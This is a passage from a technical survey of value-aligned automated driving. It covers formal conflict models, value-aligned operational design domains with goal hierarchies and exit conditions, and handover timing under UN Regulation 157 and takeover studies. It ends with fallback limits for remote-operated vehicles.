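| Obey the speed limit | Traffic law | −2.3 points |
| Keep a safe following gap | Efficiency | +2.6 points |

Two top-tier rules got worse and one bottom-tier rule got better, but the controller didn't necessarily give up road safety for longer gaps. The losses were concentrated in the scenes where it strayed furthest from the human driver's path, and the gaps may be better because a replayed human can't react to the simulated traffic. Still, under strict priority no improvement in following distance could make up for leaving the road, whereas an average over 16 rules lets one offset the other.

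The controller also records how far it relaxes each rule in every cycle, so an engineer can later see which rules it relaxed. Across the recorded drives, it relaxed the road-edge rule in 4.9% of steps and the collision buffer in 2.5%, but the speed limit in only 1.6%, although the speed limit is in a lower tier. Twelve of the 25 rules in the full evaluation, including those on stop signs and on yielding at crossings, have no term of their own in the controller, so it records nothing for them.

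## Domains that carry a value ranking: conflicts, goal hierarchies and limits of autonomy

The methods for choosing between manoeuvres assume that the car may make the choice. A carmaker might let a car weigh fuel against time, but not one person's life against another's, and an ordinary ODD has no place to record this difference. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette et al., 2025) proposes a value-aligned operational design domain (VODD), an extended domain that records it. A VODD states which goals a system may trade off in given conditions and when the system must pass control to someone else.

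To write one, designers first have to find where such trade-offs arise. Rakow and colleagues do this with a formal model of conflict that Rakow helped develop six years earlier.

### A model of conflict

*Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019) takes the outline of its model from peace research. In 1969 Johan Galtung described a conflict as a triangle of incompatible goals, opposing actions and inconsistent beliefs, so each vehicle in the model has goals, possible actions, and beliefs that may be false.

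If both vehicles have complete information, A and B are in conflict when:

- A could achieve all its goals if B did what A asked.
- B could achieve all its goals if A did what B asked.
- Nothing they could do together would achieve both sets of goals.

Two cars that approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends, each with the goal of going first, meet all three conditions.

Real vehicles have less information than this. In Damm and colleagues' running example, car A is on a two-lane motorway with an obstacle ahead in its lane, while car B approaches from behind in the left lane. A's radar indicates that B is fast, but its lidar (a laser sensor) indicates that B is slow. A keeps two groups of "possible worlds", one for each speed, instead of averaging the readings, and looks for a strategy that achieves its goals in all of these worlds.

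If A is in no hurry, it can stay in its lane until B has passed, which works whether B is fast or slow. Contradictory evidence about B's speed therefore doesn't create a conflict by itself. But if A's goal is to pull out behind B if B is fast and ahead of B if B is slow, pulling out behind and pulling out ahead each fail in some of the possible worlds, so A believes it is in conflict with B.

The formal definition covers both what B might do and how fast it is going. Φ_A and Φ_B are the best sets of goals that A and B can each achieve. A plan for both cars is a pair (δ_A, δ_B′), where δ_A is what A does and δ_B′ is the help A needs from B. A believes it may be in conflict if, for every pair that secures Φ_A, there is a possible world in which B could pursue Φ_B by doing δ_B instead, and (δ_A, δ_B) would not achieve both Φ_A and Φ_B. The definition assumes that B pursues its own goals without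 trying to help or hinder A.

Rakow and colleagues put it more loosely. An agent is in conflict when, given its beliefs, no available strategy clearly outperforms the others. They keep the distinction between what is true and what the agent believes, which gives four cases:

| | A believes there is a conflict | A believes there is none |
|---|---|---|
| No plan achieves both sets of goals | Actual and believed | Actual but unnoticed |
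| Some plan achieves both | Merely believed | No conflict |

A message can resolve a conflict that exists only in the cars' beliefs. Damm and colleagues suggest four steps, each requiring more cooperation and leaving less privacy than the last. In their example, car A wants to move into the fast lane, where car B is driving. B first shares its observations, such as its own speed. If B might still brake, A asks about its plans. If B won't share them, A asks it to adopt A's goal and keep its speed up. The two negotiate over which goals to sacrifice only if all this fails. Both then keep the goal of avoiding a collision, and A gives up its immediate lane change because B is in the fast lane.

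The first step depends on B reporting honestly. A gives B's message more weight than its own sensor data, although B gains from any report that keeps A out of the left lane.

In the negotiation, a weight function assigns a whole number to every combination of goals, and the procedure selects the achievable combination with the highest number. Damm and colleagues describe the goals as partially ordered, but this numbering makes every pair of combinations comparable. A VODD allows incomparable goals, so using this procedure in one would require replacing the weights, perhaps with a rulebook.

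Damm and colleagues tested the procedure on a toy problem with Yices, a solver similar to Z3. Two cars jump from position to position on a two-lane road, and any other traffic counts as part of the environment. The analysis covers only a single moment, and they show that it always finishes, but only under assumptions they call artificial. The procedure may be good enough for use during design, but it is far from ready for use in a moving car.

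### An imagined agent for the car's obligations

Some conflicts involve only one vehicle's decision. When one lorry slowly overtakes another on a motorway, the lorry being overtaken could slow down to shorten the manoeuvre and let the traffic behind pass sooner. No rule requires this, and its driver would lose time. Rakow and colleagues call a situation a value conflict when every available option compromises some relevant value, so everyday trade-offs like this count along with the classic dilemmas.

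They add an imagined agent, E, to fit these cases into a two-agent model. E's goals are the social and moral obligations of the real agent, A. When A is the lorry, its goal is to deliver on time, and E's is to keep traffic flowing.

Unlike another road user, E has no actions that could upset A's plans, and A can always disregard it. The formal definition is therefore much simpler and doesn't need δ_B or δ_B′. Provided that A could achieve each set of goals separately, the two sets conflict exactly when no single plan of A's achieves both. A lorry with ten minutes to spare has no conflict because it can ease off and still deliver on time, but a lorry with no time to spare can't do both.

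But the device also removes the reason to negotiate. A has to negotiate with car B because B can refuse to give way, but E has nothing to bargain with. The designers therefore have to decide beforehand how far A should go to satisfy E.

E's goals may also conflict with one another, for example when a car should move over for an ambulance but keep clear of a cyclist. Under the 2019 definition, the weight function would then select E's best achievable combination of goals. Choosing the weights would therefore mean answering the hardest question, how to rank one obligation against another, before comparing E's goals with A's.

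### Finding out what people value

Designers can use established methods to find out what should go into E. Value Sensitive Design combines conceptual, empirical and technical studies to bring the concerns of affected people into a design. ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, an international standard based on IEEE 7000-2021, sets out a process for addressing ethical concerns during system development. Both emphasise asking stakeholders what matters to them and turning the answers into requirements. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) list practical techniques such as interviews, workshops and systematic coding of what people say. They also point to a method within Value Sensitive Design for deciding which tasks to delegate to a machine and which to leave to people.

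These methods can tell a designer that cyclists value comfort and passengers value punctuality, but not in which situations the two clash. Rakow and colleagues' criticism of Value Sensitive Design is that it recognises tensions between values without treating them formally. They would use the conflict model to search for the clashes, then ask people about those. Their example is a car that overtakes cyclists too closely:

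1. The designers start with rough assumptions about values. They model the car as caring only weakly about cyclists' comfort.
2. They build a simple model of the encounter, with goals, beliefs and actions for both the car and the cyclist. It includes the distance that the car believes to be safe.
3. A program searches the situations that the model can reach and looks for conflicts. It finds overtakes that are legal but still cause discomfort.
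4. The designers show these scenes to cyclists as animations or interactive simulations, and vary the lighting and the road surface. The cyclists may reveal that splashing, noise or obstruction bothers them too.
5. The designers correct the model and repeat steps 3 and 4 until it reflects people's expectations well enough.

We begin with an inconsiderate model car because the cyclists need to see a close pass, which a car that always left plenty of room would never produce.

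However, the search can't find problems involving factors the model leaves out. If the model contains only distance and speed, the designers will learn about splashing only if a cyclist mentions it in step 4. A lot therefore depends on whom they invite. Daily bike commuters would probably tolerate closer passes than a parent carrying a child on the bike, and people who gave up cycling because of traffic may not be there at all. Step 5 also has no test for "well enough."

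Rakow and colleagues expect designers to miss things, so they want the process to continue once the cars are on the road. Suppose a cyclist complains about a car that passed legally and left a normal gap. If the car logged only distance and speed, engineers may be unable to explain the complaint. They can then start logging light, road conditions and splashing, and refine the model until they can explain the conflict.

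None of this settles how much the cyclist's comfort should count against the passenger's time. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) assigns numerical weights in a similar overtaking case. It models a policymaker who cares about lane discipline, a driver who cares about time and a cyclist who cares about clearance, and weights them equally before trying other weights. This produces an answer, but equal weighting is also a judgement, and a cyclist might reasonably object that a minute of somebody's time and a cyclist's fright shouldn't count equally.

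### Three ways to dissolve a conflict

Suppose the analysis shows that a prototype has two goals, g_t (save travel time) and g_c (avoid causing discomfort to vulnerable road users). The car passes cyclists closely and can't detect their discomfort, so the conflict is actual but unnoticed. Rakow and colleagues offer one remedy for each corner of Galtung's triangle:

- Beliefs: improve the car's perception so that it recognises signs of discomfort.
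- Behaviour: disable close overtakes of cyclists.
- Goals: relax the travel-time goal and give priority to a wider gap.

They conclude that changing any one of the three can remove the conflict. Whether it does depends on how much time the car has. If a cyclist is riding at 18 km/h along 600 metres of narrow road where the car could otherwise drive at 50 km/h, staying behind the cyclist delays the car by about 77 seconds.

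| Remedy | Car with 2 minutes to spare | Car with 30 seconds to spare |
|---|---|---|
| Better perception | Waits and achieves both goals | Detects the conflict, but no plan achieves both goals |
| No close overtakes | Waits and achieves both goals | Waits and arrives late |
| Travel-time goal relaxed by a minute | Waits and achieves both goals | Waits and achieves g_c and the relaxed g_t |

For the car in a hurry, better perception only reveals a conflict that had gone unnoticed. This fits Rakow and colleagues' general account, in which better beliefs remove conflicts that exist only in the system's beliefs. Disabling close overtakes protects the cyclist, but it implicitly ranks g_c ≻ g_t. Only the third remedy makes both goals achievable, and only because someone has accepted the extra minute.

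The checklist is still useful because a designer who finds a conflict can ask whether a sensor or a different manoeuvre would remove it, and may not have to rank anything. *Brake or Drive* (Rakow and Schwammberger, 2023) gives the example of a small pizza delivery robot that is so light that it never has to choose between giving way to an ambulance and respecting the weight limit of the bridge ahead.

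### From the moral ODD to the VODD

*Brake or Drive* is the forerunner of the VODD. The term "moral ODD" is older: Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues used it in 2021. They argued that an ODD, which covers what a system can do, should also cover what it ought to do. For example, a person can use a hammer as a weapon but ought to use it on nails. A car's moral ODD might contain reasons such as safety, shorter journeys and independence for older people. They also applied the idea to hiring software, where an employer may want more applicants and the applicants may want control over how they present themselves.

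Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues don't expect a moral ODD to have sharp boundaries, because moral considerations are hard to quantify and people disagree about them. In their view, no yes-or-no check can establish whether a system is inside its moral ODD. People have to deliberate, and may conclude that they shouldn't use the system at all.

Rakow and Schwammberger called for "moral operational domains" that define which moral decisions a car may make in which situations, and when it has to make them. Several parties would each supply a moral theory. The legislature's would have the highest priority and the manufacturer's a much lower one, and an owner could add personal values such as saving fuel. The car would sort its options into rough classes, from morally very good to bad, and estimate its confidence in each classification. If its confidence was too low, it would return the decision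 to a person. A follow-up paper, *Why we Need a Notion of Conflict for Autonomous Traffic Agents* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2024), introduced the idea of conflict to identify situations in which a car has difficulty deciding.

By 2025, goals had taken the place of moral theories. A VODD has two parts:

- The **scope of autonomy** is a hierarchy of goals that the car may sacrifice on its own authority, in line with their relative importance. The hierarchy may be partial, and goals on the same level are incomparable.
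- The **domain** is a set of conditions. Entry conditions must hold before the car starts using the VODD, and invariants must hold for as long as it does. Exit conditions end its use and name who takes over. Each condition has a required level of confidence.

Control can pass to a driver, a remote operator or an oversight system. It can also pass to another VODD, which allows the ranking to change with the context. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), the team's account for general readers, gives the example of a car that takes its passenger to an important meeting. Punctuality ranks above saving energy on that trip, but the order might be reversed on a leisure trip. The ordinary ODD could be the same for both trips, since the road and the weather could be identical.

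### The motorway example

Rakow and colleagues work through one VODD, for a car on a motorway. The car is allowed to trade off three goals: reducing emissions, minimising travel time and supporting smooth traffic flow. All three are incomparable in the goal hierarchy. The driver has accepted up to 20% more travel time.

| Type | Condition | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The car doesn't plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds | It may start using the VODD |
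| Invariant | It doesn't plan to leave within 30 seconds | Must stay true |
| Invariant | Its mission is to reach location Z | Must stay true |
| Invariant | It is on the motorway in normal traffic | Must stay true |
| Exit | 85% confidence that the trip will exceed the 20% tolerance | It asks the driver |
| Exit | 70% confidence that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds | It transfers control |

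At 120 km/h, a car covers 2 km in 60 seconds and 1 km in 30. The stricter limit for entry presumably prevents the car from repeatedly entering and leaving the VODD. If both limits were 30 seconds, it could enter and have to leave a moment later. With a 60-second limit for entry, it normally has at least half a minute before its planned turn-off ends its authority. Shakeri's simple test for being inside an ODD has no such margin.

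The goal hierarchy does much less. Suppose the car has 60 km of motorway left, had planned to drive at 120 km/h, and is among traffic doing 110. It considers three speeds, and for simplicity assume that matching the traffic is best for flow and that driving slower than everyone else is worst:

| Speed | Time for 60 km | Emissions | Traffic flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h | 30 minutes | Highest | In between |
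| 110 km/h | About 33 minutes | In between | Best |
| 100 km/h | 36 minutes | Lowest | Worst |

Each of the three speeds does better than each of the others on some goal. With no priorities among the goals, the speeds are incomparable and the hierarchy rules none of them out. It could rule out only an option that was worse on some goal and better on none, such as speeding up and braking for no reason. Rakow and colleagues leave the remaining choice to the car's "situational judgement", so the designers still need a method for choosing among unranked options, with its weights or tie-breaks.

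The driver's tolerance for delay affects the car's behaviour more than the official value hierarchy, which does not cover fuel or time. At 100 km/h the trip takes 20% longer than planned, which is the most the driver allows. At 90 km/h it would take 40 minutes, a third longer than planned, and the car would have to ask the driver first. The tolerance that the driver set in advance therefore limits how much fuel the car can save without asking.

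If the designers do rank the goals, the ranking affects the car's speed. The car drives at 120 km/h when travel time ranks first and slows to 100 km/h when emissions rank first. Without the tolerance, it would go even slower in the second case. AIhub's meeting trip and leisure trip would then differ as intended.

Rakow and colleagues suggest that the car could refine the order later by learning from user feedback. This seems risky for these goals because a passenger notices arriving late but not the emissions, and the drivers stuck behind the car can't give feedback. A car that learned from its passengers would probably put travel time first.

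Even without a ranking, the list of goals states what the car may give up without asking. Safety isn't on the list, so the car has no authority to trade it for any of the three goals that are. An ordinary ODD doesn't include the permission to sacrifice goals that a VODD does. The closest thing to it is the cyber-defence domain of Kang and colleagues, which lists the actions an agent may take.

The confidence levels also mean something different from those in *Brake or Drive* (2023). There, the car's confidence could be low because its sensors were poor or because moral views clashed, and either could send the decision back to a person. In the motorway example, 85% and 70% refer only to predictions about the trip. The car might be certain about the traffic, have no grounds for choosing between emissions and punctuality, and still choose. As with unranked rules in a rulebook, that is harmless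 only if the designers had no preference between the two.

### Gaps between the conditions

The two exits cover a car that is running late and a car that has to leave the motorway, but the car's authority can also end in other ways. Suppose a 60-minute trip runs into a jam that will add 8 minutes. The traffic is no longer normal, so an invariant has failed and the car has lost its authority to trade off the three goals. Yet neither exit applies, because the delay is only about 13% of the trip, well within the driver's tolerance, and the car has no need to leave the motorway. The example does not include anyone to take over in this case.

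The same thing happens if the passenger changes the destination, because the mission is then no longer to reach Z. The two 30-second conditions also don't match, since the invariant covers what the car *plans* to do and the exit covers what it *must* do. A car that decides to take a turn-off to a cheaper charging station breaks the invariant without triggering the exit.

Designers can easily close these gaps by giving every invariant a matching exit that names an authority. They could also look for gaps automatically, using the kind of solver that checks ODDs to search for a situation in which some invariant is false and every exit condition is false too. If the solver finds one, such as the jam, the VODD has a gap. For this search, the designers would need an exact definition of "normal traffic", which Rakow and colleagues hope to write in a formal graphical language called Traffic Sequence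 Charts.

The confidence levels for leaving a domain are harder to get right. Requiring high confidence before a car enters a domain is cautious, but requiring it before the car leaves makes the car less cautious, because it carries on when it isn't sure. Suppose the car estimates an 80% chance of exceeding the driver's tolerance. That is below the required 85%, so it doesn't ask the driver. If its estimates are accurate and don't change, four out of five drivers in this position will arrive later than they had agreed to, without having been consulted. A lower level would mean more needless questions. The example gives no reasons for its figures, and the right ones surely depend on how bad a needless question is compared with a missed one.

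Only a trial could show how often such things matter, and Rakow and colleagues report no implementation of VODDs or experiment with them. Rakow, Collenette and colleagues published a refereed short version of the work, *On the Vision of Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents Through Conflict Sensitivity*, in July 2026. Its abstract presents the same combination of decision scopes and handover rules, and "vision" in the new title is a fair description.

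In *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, Jones, Wray and Laird (2026) ask what an agent needs to know when its constraints conflict in situations its training may not have covered. They conclude from analysis and case studies that it has to combine normative, pragmatic and situational understanding. A VODD mostly supplies the normative part, so the car still has to recognise that a cyclist is uncomfortable or that the traffic is no longer normal.

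### What counts as upholding a value

Because the car can always disregard E, Rakow and colleagues need a limit on how often it may do so before it counts as misaligned. They leave the general question open but suggest goal patterns as a partial answer. A goal pattern states how often, or under which conditions, the car must achieve a goal that comes from a value. Their example requires the car to put environmental concerns ahead of driving efficiency for more than half of the total distance it travels.

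An engineer can check a pattern like this against the car's logs, which is an advantage over an instruction to "care about the environment". But a car can easily satisfy the pattern without giving anything up. For example, a 100 km trip might have a low speed limit on 60 km, where driving economically takes no extra time. The car puts the environment first on those 60 km and speed first on the other 40. It scores 60% and passes, although it chose speed on every kilometre where the two goals conflicted.

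Counting only the distance on which the goals conflict would reduce this car's score to zero. But the score would then depend on which conflicts the car detects, and a manufacturer could improve it by building a car that detects fewer. Someone other than the manufacturer would probably have to define what counts as a conflict. The pattern also needs a set time period, because a car that only has to exceed half over a year can drive economically all summer and ignore emissions in the autumn.

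Requiring a goal to be met in only a share of cases might be acceptable for emissions, since roughly the total matters and a saving on one trip can make up for waste on another. It makes much less sense for a value owed to individuals. A car that left plenty of room for 60% of cyclists would satisfy a "more than half" pattern even though it frightened the other 40%. To protect cyclists, the designers need a condition that applies to every overtake, perhaps with listed exceptions. Goal patterns in Rakow and colleagues' sense can also take that form, since they may specify conditions instead of frequencies, but the designers then have to go back to writing rules and ranking them.

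### Decisions a machine should not make

Some value conflicts may not belong in any car's scope of autonomy. Rakow and colleagues support this by citing the German government's ethics commission on automated driving. Fourteen philosophers, lawyers, theologians, engineers and consumer advocates spent ten months on the subject, according to *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, TUM's interview with commission member Christoph Lütge. Their report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 ethical rules.

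Several of the rules are priorities that designers could write into a goal hierarchy. A summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research body, includes putting human life first, not weighing people by personal characteristics, and accepting damage to property to prevent injury to people. German and EU lawmakers later took up the first two principles.

The commission did not rank one life against another. Futurism's *Germany Drafts World's First Ethical Guidelines for Self-Driving Cars* quotes the report as saying that such decisions depend on the actual situation, including unpredictable behaviour by the people involved, and so "cannot be clearly standardized" in advance. The TUM interview has the blunter headline "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies".

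The German priorities resolve only part of AIhub's opening example, in which a dog runs into the road. The car can carry on and hit it, steer into the roadside barrier, or swerve towards an oncoming automated car that might make room. AIhub describes the last two as risking only material damage, which seems to understate the danger of a possible head-on crash. If anyone is in either car, swerving into the other lane puts human life at risk, and the German priorities rule it out when hitting the dog would endanger nobody. The priorities in iMOVE's summary don't cover whether to wreck an empty car to save the dog. Designers could reasonably specify that in a VODD.

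It is harder to decide whether a choice between two human lives belongs in the car's scope of autonomy. The designers can leave it out, so that an exit condition hands the choice to somebody else, but nobody can take over in half a second. Rakow and Schwammberger recognised this in 2023, and thought that a car without moral guidance would most likely behave badly in emergencies too short to bring a human back in. If the car brakes and stays in its lane because it has no other instruction, whoever programmed that default has still influenced who gets hurt. An exit condition can therefore keep a car from choosing between emissions and punctuality against its driver's wishes, because there are minutes to spare, but it can't keep the car from making the decisions that worried the commission most.

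The German rules also require that it be clear in every driving situation whether the human or the computer is responsible for driving. A VODD could apply the same standard to trade-offs, but the motorway example doesn't yet meet it. During the 8-minute jam, the car no longer has the authority to weigh travel time against emissions, and nobody has told the driver to do it.

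## Handover of control: triggers, timing and fallback

The car in the 8-minute jam needs an exit condition that specifies who takes over. It must also get that person's attention, give them enough time to respond, and have a fallback if they don't.

The car can hand the driver a decision, which Rakow and colleagues call "conflict delegation", or the driving itself, which they call "conflict transfer". For example, the driver might tap "save fuel" on a screen while the car keeps driving, or take over the steering before roadworks.

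### The steps of a handover

Both kinds of handover can follow the same steps. A state machine, which lists a system's possible states and the conditions for moving between them, is a compact way to write these steps down. The conditions here depend on three distances:

- L is the distance left before the car reaches the limit of its ODD or its authority.
- R is the distance it covers while it waits for a response.
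- F is the distance it needs for its fallback, such as a controlled stop.

The car has to start its fallback when L shrinks to F, so an answer is useful only until then. To leave time for an answer, the car has to ask while L is at least R + F.

| State | Condition for leaving it | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | The car predicts a limit, and L has fallen to R + F plus a margin | Choosing a recipient |
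| Driving | A severe fault occurs | Falling back |
| Choosing a recipient | Somebody with the authority to respond is available | Asking and explaining |
| Choosing a recipient | Nobody is available | Falling back |
| Asking and explaining | The recipient responds | Confirming |
| Asking and explaining | L reaches F without a response | Falling back |
| Confirming | The recipient is attentive and in control, or has given a clear answer | Handed over |
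| Confirming | The check fails and L is still above F | Asking and explaining |
| Confirming | The check fails and L has reached F | Falling back |
| Falling back | The recipient responds late but passes the check | Handed over |
| Falling back | The car comes to a standstill | Stopped |

The car keeps driving while it chooses a response, asks the driver to take over and confirms that the driver has done so. There is enough time for this before a turn-off that has been on the route for an hour. But if the car runs into a sudden fog bank, it is immediately outside its ODD, so the lead time L is zero. It must either keep driving outside its ODD while it waits for the driver, or start its fallback without waiting.

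Designers also have to decide what counts as a limit. ISO (2024) notes in its framework for minimal risk manoeuvres that many events can trigger one and that the industry has no agreed way to classify these events.

### The times in the UN rules

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) specifies most of these conditions for automated lane keeping systems. Such a system drives at up to 130 km/h on roads that have a central barrier and are closed to pedestrians and cyclists. A driver must stay available to respond to a request to take over, which the regulation calls a "transition demand".

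For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car has to ask early enough that it could still stop before getting there. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, it has to ask as soon as it detects the problem. The main times are:

| Situation | What the car has to do |
|---|---|
| The driver leaves the seat | Issue a demand once the driver has been away for more than 1 second |
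| The driver seems unavailable | Warn at once, and issue a demand within 15 seconds if nothing changes |
| The driver doesn't respond to a demand | Make the warning stronger, and add a physical one such as vibration, within 4 seconds |
| The driver still doesn't respond | Start a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand |
| The car or the system has a severe failure | It may start the manoeuvre immediately |

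In the manoeuvre, the car normally aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s². At 120 km/h it covers 33.3 metres a second, so it travels about 333 metres during the 10-second wait. Braking then takes another 8.3 seconds and 139 metres. If it doesn't slow down while waiting, the distances are:

| Speed | 10-second wait (R) | Braking at 4 m/s² (F) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
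| 120 km/h | 333 m | 139 m | 472 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

A car travelling at 120 km/h must therefore request a handover at least 472 metres before a planned limit. The 30-second exit condition in the value-aligned motorway example leaves 1,000 metres, so the car could wait nearly 26 seconds, travelling 861 metres, before it had to brake.

Under Regulation 157, a driver has taken over only when they have taken hold of the wheel and the system has confirmed that they are attentive, for example by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. Once the car has issued a demand, it can end it only by handing over or by starting the manoeuvre, so the demand continues even if the fog clears after three seconds. This makes sense for driving, because a driver who has just been startled shouldn't have to guess who is in control. But it would be better to let the car withdraw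 a question about fuel and punctuality once the jam has cleared.

If a driver falls unconscious, the system may still treat them as available for up to 30 seconds after the last sign of availability, such as a blink or head movement. It then warns the driver for up to 15 seconds and issues a transition demand lasting at least 10 seconds. At 120 km/h, the car could travel nearly 2 km between the driver's collapse and coming to a stop, which is acceptable only because the car can still drive itself.

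Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a transition demand as a demand to assume control by the end of a "transition period", but the definition doesn't give the period's length. According to AUTOCRYPT, the UN rules of June 2026 require a system that relies on a human fallback to check that the person is ready before transferring control. If nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the rules' term for the result of a fallback. The rules set out when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how or exactly what it should look like, according to a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The vehicle would normally end up fully stopped with its parking brake on.

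Since the 2026 rules rely mainly on the safety case, a manufacturer will probably have to argue that its system gives people enough time to take control. To do that, it needs evidence about how long people take.

### How quickly drivers take over

Regulators have long argued about how many seconds a driver should get to take over. At a UN meeting on automatic steering in 2015, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese side expected 4 seconds for safety, and the Dutch side called that "already the minimum". The minutes also list sudden events and system failures as the critical cases, because the car can't request a takeover in advance. Under Regulation 157, the warning now gets stronger at 4 seconds.

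Drivers usually react faster than that in experiments. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, whose mean takeover times averaged about 2.7 seconds. A car at 120 km/h travels about 91 metres in that time. The means ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers were slower when they held a device such as a phone, and faster when the situation was urgent.

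The average takeover time is a poor basis for a time limit because many drivers are slower. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, studied non-urgent takeovers. They had 26 people ride in a simulated automated car, either watching the system or reading a newspaper, and asked them to take over from time to time. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Their times tended to be longer and vary more when they were reading.

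At 120 km/h under Regulation 157, a car that started its fallback as early as possible, 10 seconds after the demand, would have stopped at about 18 seconds, well before the slowest of these drivers responded. The stronger warning after 4 seconds would presumably have made some of them respond sooner. Still, 10 seconds seems long enough for most drivers to get their hands on the wheel, and the minimal risk manoeuvre exists for the few who need longer.

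### Can anyone settle a value conflict in ten seconds?

A driver who has to make a decision after taking the wheel also needs time to understand the surrounding traffic. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting from 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct where the other cars were and how fast each was going. People's memory of the positions stopped improving with clips of around 7 to 12 seconds, but their estimates of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

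So a driver who looks up from a newspaper may need most of the 10 seconds to work out where the other cars are, before weighing a cyclist's comfort against a passenger's lateness. None of these experiments measured how long people take to make such a choice, but it is very unlikely to be quicker than taking hold of the steering wheel.

Rakow and colleagues' design contains a separate component for handing over conflicts. It estimates the last feasible point for receiving a resolution (where L equals F in the state machine) and prepares a fallback manoeuvre in case nobody answers by then. It also produces an explanation suited to what the recipient already knows.

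The explanation comes from the system's model of the conflict, so it covers the goal, the situation as the system perceives it, and the intended behaviour. A driver who is running late might read, "Jam ahead. You'll arrive 14 minutes late, 2 more than you allowed. Hurry afterwards and use more fuel?" These 18 words take four or five seconds to read. A remote operator, unlike the driver, would also need to be told why the trip matters, where the car is and what the passenger had agreed to. At about four words a second, a 40-word message would take up all of the 10 seconds.

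The fallback needs as much thought as the message. If the driver ignores a question about fuel, the car should keep driving in some default way, for example at the speed of the traffic around it, rather than stop on the motorway. That default then determines which goal takes priority whenever the driver is asleep, on the phone or tired of being asked. Designers who hand a question to the driver because they couldn't rank two goals therefore still have to rank them, at least provisionally, in case nobody answers.

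There are several ways to give people more time:

- **Ask earlier.** If traffic data shows a jam 10 km ahead, the driver of a car doing 120 km/h has up to five minutes to choose. Early predictions are less certain, though, so the car will ask some questions that turn out to be unnecessary.
- **Ask before the trip.** The driver's 20% tolerance for delay is an answer given in advance, without any time pressure. It works only for conflicts that somebody foresaw, and a driver may feel differently about a 20% delay once it means missing a flight.
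- **Slow down.** Regulation 157 allows a car to reduce speed while it waits for the driver. At 60 km/h, the last 1,000 metres take a minute instead of 30 seconds. On a busy motorway this also holds up and may endanger the traffic behind, so buying time is itself a trade-off.
- **Ask somebody who is already paying attention.** A trained remote operator won't be reading a newspaper, but has to form a picture of the scene from cameras, and needs a working connection.

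None of these helps when a collision is about to happen. When a crash can be prevented only by braking at 5 m/s² or more, Regulation 157 requires the system to perform an emergency manoeuvre and lets it delay handing control to the driver until the danger has passed.

### Remote drivers and lost connections

Remote operators can help in two ways. In remote assistance, the operator gives the automated system information or advice, and the system does the driving. In remote driving, the operator steers and brakes from a distance. Companies often present both as a solution for any situation the automated system can't handle.

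*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) objects that this answer fails where people need it. For example, a car arrives at a construction site outside its ODD and calls a remote operator to take it through, but the connection drops halfway. The operator can no longer stop the car, and the automated system can't be relied on to stop it safely because it wasn't designed for construction sites. The paper calls this an undefined state. The car might hit a worker, or brake so hard that somebody runs into it.

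The usual precaution is to allow remote driving only where the mobile network is good. Planners can also choose routes by network quality, reduce speed when the signal gets worse, or keep a corridor in front of the car free so it always has room to brake. Brettin and colleagues think none of these measures can guarantee a connection, because the manufacturer doesn't control the phone masts or how many other people are using them.

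They propose a different boundary. Let M be the set of conditions in which the vehicle can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without any connection. Remote operation is allowed only inside M:

ODD for remote operation ⊆ M

A lost connection then triggers a fallback that the vehicle was built to perform. Their worked example is a motorway with a limit of 80 km/h, and a vehicle whose automated system can't drive in rain but which can still stop itself safely in it:

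| Weather | Automated system | Remote operator |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | May drive | May drive |
| Rain | May not drive | May drive |
| Snow | May not drive | May not drive |

An authority could permit this vehicle in Berlin in summer but not in winter. The vehicle could handle a snow shower in July by performing its fallback manoeuvre as the snow began.

Brettin and colleagues accept that the proposal restricts how far remote driving can extend a car's domain, and that some construction sites will be off limits altogether. They also concede that a system able to stop a car safely with no human to fall back on is really a level 4 system, although its job is much smaller than driving through the site. Many companies hoped that remote operators would spare them from building such a system.

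Experts also disagree about which system should perform the fallback. Brettin and colleagues want a dedicated system used only to reach a minimal risk condition. By their account, the ISO framework assigns this manoeuvre to the automated driving system itself. A separate system seems safer when the main one is outside its domain, since otherwise the backup is the same software that has just issued a takeover request. But it adds a second system that has to recognise workers, barriers and cones, and could misidentify them.

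The paper is a conceptual argument with no experiment, and one of its four authors works for Vay, a remote-driving company. It builds on earlier simulations by some of the same researchers, in which a remotely driven car loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another car behind it. A rear-end collision was likely even when the car braked as gently as a human driver would, so braking alone is a poor substitute for a planned manoeuvre.

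Brettin and colleagues suggest that operating outside the permitted domain might be justified if a passenger is in immediate danger, or if remotely driven vehicles could rescue people from a natural disaster. In these cases the boundary depends on a value ordering, because somebody has to decide, ideally before an emergency, how great the danger must be to outweigh the risk of losing the connection.

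A remote operator who only answers a question creates far less risk than one who takes over the driving, as long as the car is still inside its ODD. If the connection fails while the operator is deciding whether saving fuel or arriving on time matters more, the car keeps driving with its default priority.

### Carrying on after a fault

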